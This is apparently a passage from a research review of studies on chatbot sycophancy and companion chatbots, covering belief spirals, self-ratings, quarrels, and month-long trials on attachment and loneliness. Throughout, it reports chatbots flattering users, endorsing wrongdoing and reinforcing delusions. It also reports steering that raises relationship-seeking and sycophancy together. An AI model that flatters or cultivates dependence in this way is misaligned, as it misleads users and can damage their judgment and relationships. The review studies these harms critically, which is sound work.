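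Konigsberg then had each simulated user talk to a friend who trusted her. Informed users affected their friends' beliefs 85% to 95% as much as naive users did. This measure compares the friend's beliefs with what they would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot, so an informed user would also count as having affected her friend if she learned nothing from a flattering chatbot and had nothing true to pass on.

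The best evidence that real people take a chatbot's flattery into account comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how much to invest or give away. Some participants then talked to a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, among those who talked to the chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among those who did not. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

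Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which the chatbot shifts its honest opinion towards the user's. Suppose one investor expects a return of 10% and another expects 2%. The chatbot's honest estimate is 6%, but it tells the first investor 8% and the second 4%. Each investor then averages their own estimate with what they believe is the chatbot's honest one. If both know that it shifts its answers by two points, they can work out the 6% and end up at 8% and 4%. If neither suspects a shift, they end up at 9% and 3%, which is still closer together than before. Only a shift of more than four points would move unsuspecting investors' estimates further apart.

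The two models have such different results mainly because their flattering replies contain different information. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a flattering reply still includes the chatbot's honest opinion, while in the model by Chandra and colleagues it may be invented to suit the user. The experiment's chatbot was closer to the first kind, since nearly two in five of its arguments went against the user's leaning. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, people's choices were about as far apart as without a chatbot. A companion that takes the user's side every night might be worse than either version of the experiment's chatbot, but the experiment didn't test this, since it used single conversations about unemotional decisions.

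### What the models leave out

Most users in these models want only to be right. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds a liking for flattery. The strength of the feedback loop is this liking multiplied by how strongly the chatbot echoes the user. In the simplest version, a suspicion fades if the loop is weaker than the user's natural tendency to return to a balanced view. Above that threshold, even a slight suspicion grows, and at twice the threshold it settles at a confidence of about 90%. Strong outside evidence can reverse this. If the model is right, the same chatbot could be harmless to one user and harmful to another, but nobody has measured the threshold for real people.

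None of the models deals with self-worth. If a man believes that he ruins every friendship, the models count a compliment as evidence against that belief, but self-verification theory suggests he may not believe the compliment. The models also assume that the truth stays fixed, but he may make his belief come true by withdrawing from his friends.

Simulated users never get bored or annoyed and stay for all 100 rounds, but real users react to flattery in different ways. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online posts about ChatGPT, found that some people stopped trusting its feedback because it would validate anything. About 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 1.3% reported a loss of trust, although people who post about it may not be typical. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment,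 participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. If users tire of flattery, some spirals may end before they become serious, but the users who like it most will probably stay longest.

The basic models also leave out friends. Ghosh and colleagues simulate a network in which people influence one another as well as talking to chatbots in *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026). In the simulation, a few well-connected people who learn the truth can lead the rest to abandon a false belief. But the model assumes that these people ignore everyone else's opinions and that nobody can stop listening to them. A real user can stop talking to a friend when the friend's doubts would matter most.

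The simulated chatbots are simple as well. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot's sycophancy is fixed and it does not build on its own earlier replies. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that a company may have a reason to make its chatbot sycophantic if users mostly check the answers that surprise them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people and found that a chatbot's delusional messages strongly predicted further delusional messages from the same chatbot. A chatbot may therefore keep a false idea going even when the user has begun to doubt it.

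The naive user in the model by Chandra and colleagues gives every reply the same weight. She may become certain of something false without becoming easier to persuade about anything else. To represent acquired susceptibility, a model would have to include trust in the chatbot that grows as it agrees with her and that carries over to new subjects.

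## Experiments with a single conversation: self-ratings and certainty

Simulated users have no self-image to change, so a chatbot's effect on self-image has to be tested on real people. Three research teams had people hold one short conversation with a chatbot, or read one reply from it, and then measured how participants saw themselves or how sure they were of being right. All three found effects, but each team compared its chatbot with something different, and what the effects mean depends largely on that comparison.

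### Do self-ratings move towards the chatbot's traits?

Li and colleagues tested this most directly. They recruited American adults online, and 92 completed the study. Each participant rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. Twelve traits were flattering, such as generous and cheerful, and eight were unflattering, such as selfish and vain. Participants then exchanged messages with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. Half, chosen at random, talked about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest talked about impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

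To measure the chatbot's traits, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. It scored 87 for trustworthiness, 80 for enthusiasm and 9 for jealousy. A language model's answers to a personality test may not describe how it behaves, but participants' average ratings of the chatbot correlated strongly with its own answers (0.95).

The distance between a person and the chatbot is the sum of the gaps between them on all 20 traits:

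distance = |*p*₁ − *c*₁| + |*p*₂ − *c*₂| + … + |*p*₂₀ − *c*₂₀|

Here *p* is the person's rating of a trait and *c* is the chatbot's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. Suppose a man rates his enthusiasm at 0.60 and his jealousy at 0.30. The chatbot's ratings are 0.80 and 0.09, so these traits add 0.20 and 0.21 to the distance. If he rates his enthusiasm at 0.65 after the conversation and his other ratings stay the same, the distance shrinks by 0.05.

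Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832, a small effect (d = 0.22). Across the 20 traits, the average gap narrowed by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, from about 21 to 19. Among people who discussed impersonal topics, the distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or 0.8 points per trait, which could easily be due to chance. In the personal group, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. They may have missed the shift, but few people could detect a two-point change in how they see themselves on a trait such as cheerfulness.

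Participants' ratings also changed a good deal for other reasons. On average, a participant's two ratings of each trait differed by nearly 8 points, and the net shift towards the chatbot was about a sixth of that.

### Copying the chatbot or feeling better

The experiment had no group that filled in the questionnaire twice without a conversation, and self-ratings can converge through repetition alone, as the dispute over convergence between two people showed. Li and colleagues reply that repetition should have affected both groups, yet only the personal group shifted significantly. Their defence is reasonable, and the difference between the two groups' shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.026). But by the same reasoning, the best estimate of what the personal topics added is that difference, about 1 point per trait, rather than the full 1.8.

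A more serious problem is that GPT-4o gave itself high scores on the flattering traits and low ones on the unflattering traits, so anyone who leaves the conversation feeling better about themselves will move towards the chatbot's ratings, whether or not its personality affected them. Participants' average ratings fell on all eight unflattering traits, by a mean of 3.8 points, and rose on eight of the twelve flattering ones. The largest falls, of about 6 points each, were in "hot-tempered", "cranky" and "stingy". Recalling a proud achievement or a treasured memory for ten minutes might have this effect even if the person wrote about it in a diary instead. People whose ratings moved further towards the chatbot's also enjoyed the conversation more, as one would expect if a good mood increased both.

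The traits on which participants already outscored the chatbot provide a rough test. Ratings of these traits should have fallen if people were copying GPT-4o and risen if they merely felt better. Participants began at least 3 points above the chatbot on generosity, organisation, affection and loyalty. Their ratings for generosity and organisation then rose by less than a point each, while affection fell by about a point and loyalty by two. These results don't strongly support either explanation. An experiment with a surly or anxious chatbot would be much more informative, because copying it would make people rate themselves worse.

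Direct praise probably explains little of the shift, since only about 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits. Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts, but participants could choose to continue after five minutes, and those who were enjoying themselves may have talked longer.

Li and colleagues also found that people in the personal group became more alike. The average distance between two participants fell from 5.319 to 5.065 across 1,035 pairs. But these pairs come from only 46 people, so a change in one person's answers alters 45 distances. The statistical test treated the pairs as independent, which makes the finding look far more certain than it is.

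### How often chatbots take the user's side

GPT-4o had no instructions to flatter anyone in that experiment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot tells users that they acted well. They first measured how often 11 language models did this, using another model to sort most of the replies. They left out neutral replies and calculated

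endorsement rate = replies endorsing the user's action ÷ (replies endorsing it + replies disapproving of it)

On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. Cheng and colleagues appear to mean percentage points, because they report the difference in the same way for a second set, where the human rate was zero. That set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions described in 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

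One Reddit user wrote that they had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the most popular human answer explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable."

The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Readers had condemned every poster in the set, so any disagreement with the readers counted as sycophancy, and a model that chose its verdicts by coin toss would have scored 50%. The advice questions are more convincing because the human advisers endorsed some actions and not others, so the models could have endorsed either fewer or more actions than the advisers did.

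Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint of the same title. Newer models have since appeared. More recently, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. They found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

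### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves.

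The table shows how people who received sycophantic replies differed from those who received critical ones. The percentages are relative to the critical group's average.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
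| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, the situation most like using a companion. People know far more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's, so a chatbot's opinion presumably influences them less. A change of half a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it followed a single conversation.

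The written messages showed the same pattern. About 75% of people who read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read sycophantic ones. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) describes a man in the live chat who had argued with his partner about talking to his ex-girlfriend. He began by admitting that he might be playing down his partner's feelings, but within a few messages he had decided that she was in the wrong. Part of the explanation may be that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

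However, these experiments compared approval with disapproval. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. No group talked to a balanced chatbot or did without a chatbot. The difference in results could therefore have arisen because the critical version made people feel guilty, even if the flattering one didn't change their opinions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the design can't show the effect of talking to an AI compared with deciding alone.

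It is also unclear who was right in the live conversations, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A woman who blames herself for every argument might judge one of them more accurately after hearing that she was not at fault. Feeling right about one argument is also different from having a better self-image. The man in the example could decide that his partner was being unfair without thinking any better of himself as a partner.

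### Warm replies and AI labels

In the first experiment, half of the replies were informal and affectionate, like messages from a close friend, and half were neutral. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the stated source again had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

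Because each experiment had about 800 people, these null results make a large difference unlikely but do not rule out a small one. They also concern only a single message on a screen. A friendly greeting from an unfamiliar chatbot conveys much less warmth than a companion that remembers the user's birthday, and an AI label might matter more, or less, to someone who has used the same companion for a year.

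Warmth may still matter indirectly. Cheng and colleagues changed the replies' style but not their content, while a company that trains a chatbot to be warmer may change both. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warm were about 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs. The models' accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness or other emotions. A warm companion might therefore mislead a grieving user through what it tells her, even if its tone itself has no effect.

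In both the first experiment and the live chat, participants said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot than the critical one. They also trusted it more. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people enjoyed a more sycophantic chatbot less, but they compared it with an ordinary chatbot that already flattered users somewhat. The critical chatbot in the live chat was instructed to find the user's behaviour unacceptable. People may well prefer approval to condemnation without wanting ever more approval, which would fit both findings.

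Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, because the effects remained after they accounted for age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI. They did not specifically recruit people who were lonely, grieving or mentally ill. The results suggest that sycophancy can affect people who weren't already vulnerable, but they can't show whether it affects vulnerable people more.

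### Political certainty and feeling better than average

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The experiments included the kind of comparison group that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view, then talked to a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot validated the opinions of one group, challenged those of another, and had no special instructions for a third. A fourth group talked to it about cats and dogs.

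Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than those of the group that had talked about pets. These changes are small, but the conversations were short and people often hold firm opinions on gun control.

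GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot did not push people further in the direction they were leaning. But companion users can give their chatbot instructions, and a user who tells theirs to always back them up creates something close to the validating version.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the work to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the validating and challenging chatbots supplied facts, while others only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the challenging one. There was no such difference when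 the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

This agrees with the number-guessing experiment, in which the chatbot's choice of examples seemed to do more harm than its praise. With a companion, the one-sided facts might be a selection of the user's own memories. If a woman wonders whether her sister dislikes her, reading "your feelings are valid" may only be pleasant. A reminder of three times her sister was rude, with no mention of the weekend her sister drove two hours to help, could do more to change her mind. This extrapolates from political arguments, where the facts were usually about the world rather than the participant.

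Sycophantic chatbots also increased people's tendency to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This result bears most directly on self-image, and is surprising because the conversations were about politics. Impersonal topics had little effect on self-ratings in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but their chatbot was not instructed to validate users. Perhaps people who are told that their opinion on abortion is well reasoned take it as a compliment to their intelligence. If so, a companion could raise users' opinions of themselves without discussing their character.

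Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues also found that people called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", but in their preprint, people who talked to the critical chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often. People may generally assume that a computer is impartial and doubt this only when it challenges their political views.

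### From one conversation to months of use

All three teams measured these effects soon after the conversation or reply. Li and colleagues describe the changes in self-ratings as short-term and leave open whether they last or build up. The changes probably either fade between conversations or shrink after the first few. In the personal group, one conversation closed 8.5% of the gap between participants' self-ratings and the chatbot's. If every conversation closed the same share of the remaining gap, half the original gap would be gone after eight conversations and about 93% after thirty. Within a month, anyone who talked to GPT-4o every evening would describe themselves almost exactly as it describes itself. That is hard to believe, and a trial of three weeks of use found no effect on self-ratings.

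A temporary effect can have lasting consequences. If a man decides not to apologise to his partner tonight, she may leave him, even if he feels less sure of himself by morning. The results on conflicts may therefore matter more for companion users than the results on self-ratings, although Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

Months of use could increase the effects of sycophancy. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. In the same article, the social psychologist Anat Perry argues that people learn from the friction of dealing with others, and that the more distorted feedback they receive, the less they know how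 to get on with people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests that the main long-term risk may be to close relationships, because effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which users judge other people. A study of one conversation could easily miss that change.

Experience with AI could also protect people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the chatbot than less frequent users did (p = 0.02). They may have learned to discount its flattery, though frequent users probably differ from other people in many other ways. Weekly use of AI for work may also do little to prepare someone for a companion's compliments.

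These experiments show at most how acquired susceptibility might begin. One sycophantic conversation made people trust the chatbot more and feel more inclined to use it again, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether that trust made bad advice more convincing. Their live-chat participants received $4 for a 20-minute survey, and saying that they would probably use a chatbot again is very different from confiding in one every night for six months.

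## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

A companion's effects may fade or build up over weeks of use, and they may also change in kind. For example, a user may come to enjoy the chatbot less but find it harder to give up.

Two shorter studies suggest that some effects of chatbots grow over time while others do not. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and others with a chatbot that had no such instructions. Only the judgments that the first chatbot targeted changed, and the shift was larger two weeks later (d = 1.04 to 2.07) than at first (d = 0.74 to 1.58). Such large effects from brief chats need confirming in a bigger sample. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes an experiment in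 which a companion relieved loneliness throughout a week of daily use, but the relief did not accumulate.

### The four trials

Four randomised trials have followed people for three or four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, run by a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and varied how hard it tried to befriend them. They also gave another 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later.

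*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,364 Americans, most of whom had twelve conversations about personal problems with a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT by text or voice. The smallest trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), is the only one to use a dedicated companion app.

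| Trial | People | Length | Groups compared | Outcomes | Main result | Self-concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Five levels of relationship-seeking behaviour | Enjoyment, attachment, wellbeing, beliefs about AI | Enjoyment of friendlier chatbots fell while sadness at parting rose; no gain in wellbeing | Not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Preferred source of advice, social satisfaction, time with others, self-ratings | Sycophancy lowered satisfaction with social contact but not time spent with others | Measured; no significant change |
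| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or one of two voices; three kinds of conversation | Loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence, problematic use | No significant differences between groups | Not a main outcome |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | Loneliness, social health, relationships, continued use | No significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships | Self-esteem measured; no group comparison reported |

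The comparison group determines what each trial can show. Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot. If every version had made people lonelier by the same amount, the groups would still have looked alike. The other two trials included people who had no chatbot to talk to.

All four trials recruited people to use a chatbot on a schedule, rather than studying people who had sought one out. A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The results therefore apply better to fairly typical adults than to people who download a companion app during a difficult time, such as after a divorce.

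### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary relationship-seeking behaviour by degrees, as a drug trial varies the dose. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. They trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. Adding the vector to the activations makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. During a conversation, the calculation at one layer is

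new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the chatbot behaves as usual. At positive doses it is more relationship-seeking, which here includes joking and claiming experiences of its own, and at negative doses it is cold and formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 with Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta. In a separate check with 297 people, ratings of how sociable and humanlike the chatbot seemed rose steadily with the dose, and its replies remained coherent.

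The trial used a steered model because users can talk a chatbot out of written instructions, although instructions would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for the steered model. Over a month-long trial, a participant who persuaded a cold chatbot to act like a friend would have undone their assignment.

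However, the vector increased sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking may therefore be effects of sycophancy. Commercial companions probably combine the two as well, so the trial may be realistic in this respect, but a company couldn't use its results to decide which of them to remove.

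### Liking the chatbot less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it or continue with it). The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps opening an app that stopped being fun months ago.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding chatbots, which rose by 0.19 points per session. Ratings of the relationship-seeking ones fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about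 3 points over the month. Participants had not come to dislike them, and the novelty may have worn off. Guingrich and Graziano describe a similar result from a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people became less drawn to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, and confided in it less over seven short conversations.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported each Friday by rating how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. It also rose by about 2 points a week across the trial, and somewhat faster at higher doses. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good rather than for a weekend. That prospect could itself have made them sadder, so this is weaker evidence of growing attachment than a steady rise would have been.

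Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately for the same pay. Forty-four percent said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people who had had a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of that group said goodbye. Some of the goodbyes must have been plain politeness. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The average rates for relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots did not differ significantly, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

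People who had talked to relationship-seeking chatbots were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 6 points out of 100. A single session had no significant effect on this inclination a month later. These results are probably the trial's best evidence that repeated use increases demand, because they concern AI companionship in general and don't depend on feelings about losing one particular chatbot.

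For each participant, Kirk and colleagues then worked out whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45% of people, while 23% wanted the chatbot more but liked it less. This second pattern was more common with relationship-seeking chatbots, with one extra case for every 23 people who used them (the number needed to harm). The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a one-point drop in liking counted the same as a sharp fall. Most participants with the second pattern were probably not dependent, in the sense of still wanting or relying on the chatbot when it no longer pleased or helped them.

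Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week, whereas people in a good friendship come to feel better understood. This gives the researchers a reason to reject the comparison with an ordinary friendship, in which excitement also fades as attachment grows. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, however, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt slightly more understood as the weeks went on, although it remembered nothing between sessions. The topics may explain the difference, since all of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants discussed personal problems, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated UK policy. Users may also tire of a chatbot's claims to have feelings sooner than they tire of its agreement.

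### Why the middle dose had the strongest effects

Enjoyment, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5, below that of the friendliest chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. For example, a user who is glad to hear that her day sounds exhausting may be put off if the chatbot claims to have had a bad day too.

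The team also gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another language model score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points per year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.28, so it was below the peak but closer to it than ordinary Llama was. If the trend has continued, newer models may have reached the peak. This assumes that people would respond to other models as they did to a steered Llama, and that the scoring model's ratings of friendliness are similar to people's.

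Given these results, a company that adjusted its chatbot until users liked it best would end up near the dose that also produced the most attachment. If it tested the chatbot only in single conversations, it would also overestimate the long-term appeal of friendliness, since most of the 11-point advantage in the first session had disappeared by the twentieth.

### Memory and beliefs about AI

Half of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to a chatbot with memory. Another model summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, their feelings and the advice they had received, and the chatbot had instructions to use these summaries. Participants rated how well it remembered them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without memory. But memory had no significant effect on their wellbeing or on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot.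 It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, and made AI in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 points.

Kirk and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a friendly manner creates an illusion of memory. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the others. Four weeks of short conversations may also give a chatbot too little to remember. It probably means less to a user if a chatbot remembers her recent headache than if it remembers what her father said before he died.

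Memory could still affect users by changing how a chatbot behaves. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often become more sycophantic when they have context from earlier interactions with a user. The steering vector may have limited this effect in the trial by keeping the chatbot's manner constant. The null result suggests that being remembered has little effect in itself over a month, but it doesn't rule out harm from a commercial chatbot that becomes more agreeable as it learns about its user.

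Friendliness had much larger effects on what people believed about AI. On a scale from tool to friend, relationship-seeking chatbots moved people 14 points towards friend, although the average participant still saw the chatbot as more of a tool. This difference appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same. After the month, users of these chatbots also rated AI assistants 11 points higher on seeming conscious, and their belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings was 5 points stronger. A single session had no significant effect on that belief.

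These questions were about AI assistants in general, so a month of using one chatbot changed what people believed about assistants they had never used. Nobody in the trial had asked the chatbot to argue that AI is conscious. The change could also make users easier to manipulate in some ways. A chatbot's plea not to leave probably works better on a user who thinks the chatbot might really be hurt, but the trial did not test this.

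### Loneliness and wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues found that using relationship-seeking chatbots for a month had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing. Compared with colder chatbots, they changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average differences. The relationship-seeking chatbots did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

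People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (0.06 standard deviations). Talking about feelings did not necessarily do harm, since the emotional group had stayed the same relative to people who had only one session, while the policy group had improved. From this second comparison, which was not randomised, Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that could be spent on something more beneficial.

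Guingrich and Graziano also found no effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Their participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games, and sent in screenshots as proof. Only 155 people finished, so the trial would probably have missed any difference much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations. The Replika users did report a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. Perhaps the chatbot reminded them of what they were missing or created a need that it could not satisfy.

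People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. But their scores on the social health questionnaire were no different, so the benefit they reported may not have been real. Some participants attributed a mind to the word games, and they too reported that the games had affected their social lives more. This suggests that part of the pattern comes from people who give high ratings to everything.

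The trial also gives some evidence against the idea that companions are unusually addictive. In a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 62% of respondents had carried on with the word games for at least a few days, compared with 22% for Replika. Guingrich and Graziano looked separately at 31 Replika users with more mental health problems, more loneliness and lower self-esteem, who reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47 did. With groups this small, only a large difference would have been visible. People paid to try Replika may also be much less likely to get hooked than those who seek it out.

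In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, although the conversations differed. Participants who used the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes. They were randomly assigned a format and conversation type but chose how long to use the chatbot, so this is only a correlation. For example, the end of a marriage could make a man lonelier and also lead him to talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night.

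Guingrich and Graziano report that average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the four weeks, but point out that without a control group these changes may reflect trends in the wider population. The null result is evidence that giving a chatbot an engaging voice did little harm over a month, but not that using the chatbot had no effect.

Taking AI away from people who already use it gives a different result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said that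 without it they had asked other people for help.

Participants knew they were giving something up and may have made a special effort to see people, so the abstinence itself may not explain all of the change. But the result suggests why trials that add ten minutes of conversation a day could miss harm to users' social lives. A habit of asking ChatGPT everything may replace many small exchanges with colleagues and friends, which ten minutes of chat need not do.

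Whether a companion appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion felt better, and more connected to their university, than students without one. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the people paired with each other had first met briefly in person. Someone with nobody to text might therefore benefit from a companion even if it is a poor replacement for a friend.

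### Satisfaction with other people

The clearest sign of social harm comes from five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues with 3,075 people. Participants wanted understanding and reassurance from those close to them much more than from AI, but a sycophantic chatbot gave them more of both than a neutral one did. After a single conversation with it, they expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

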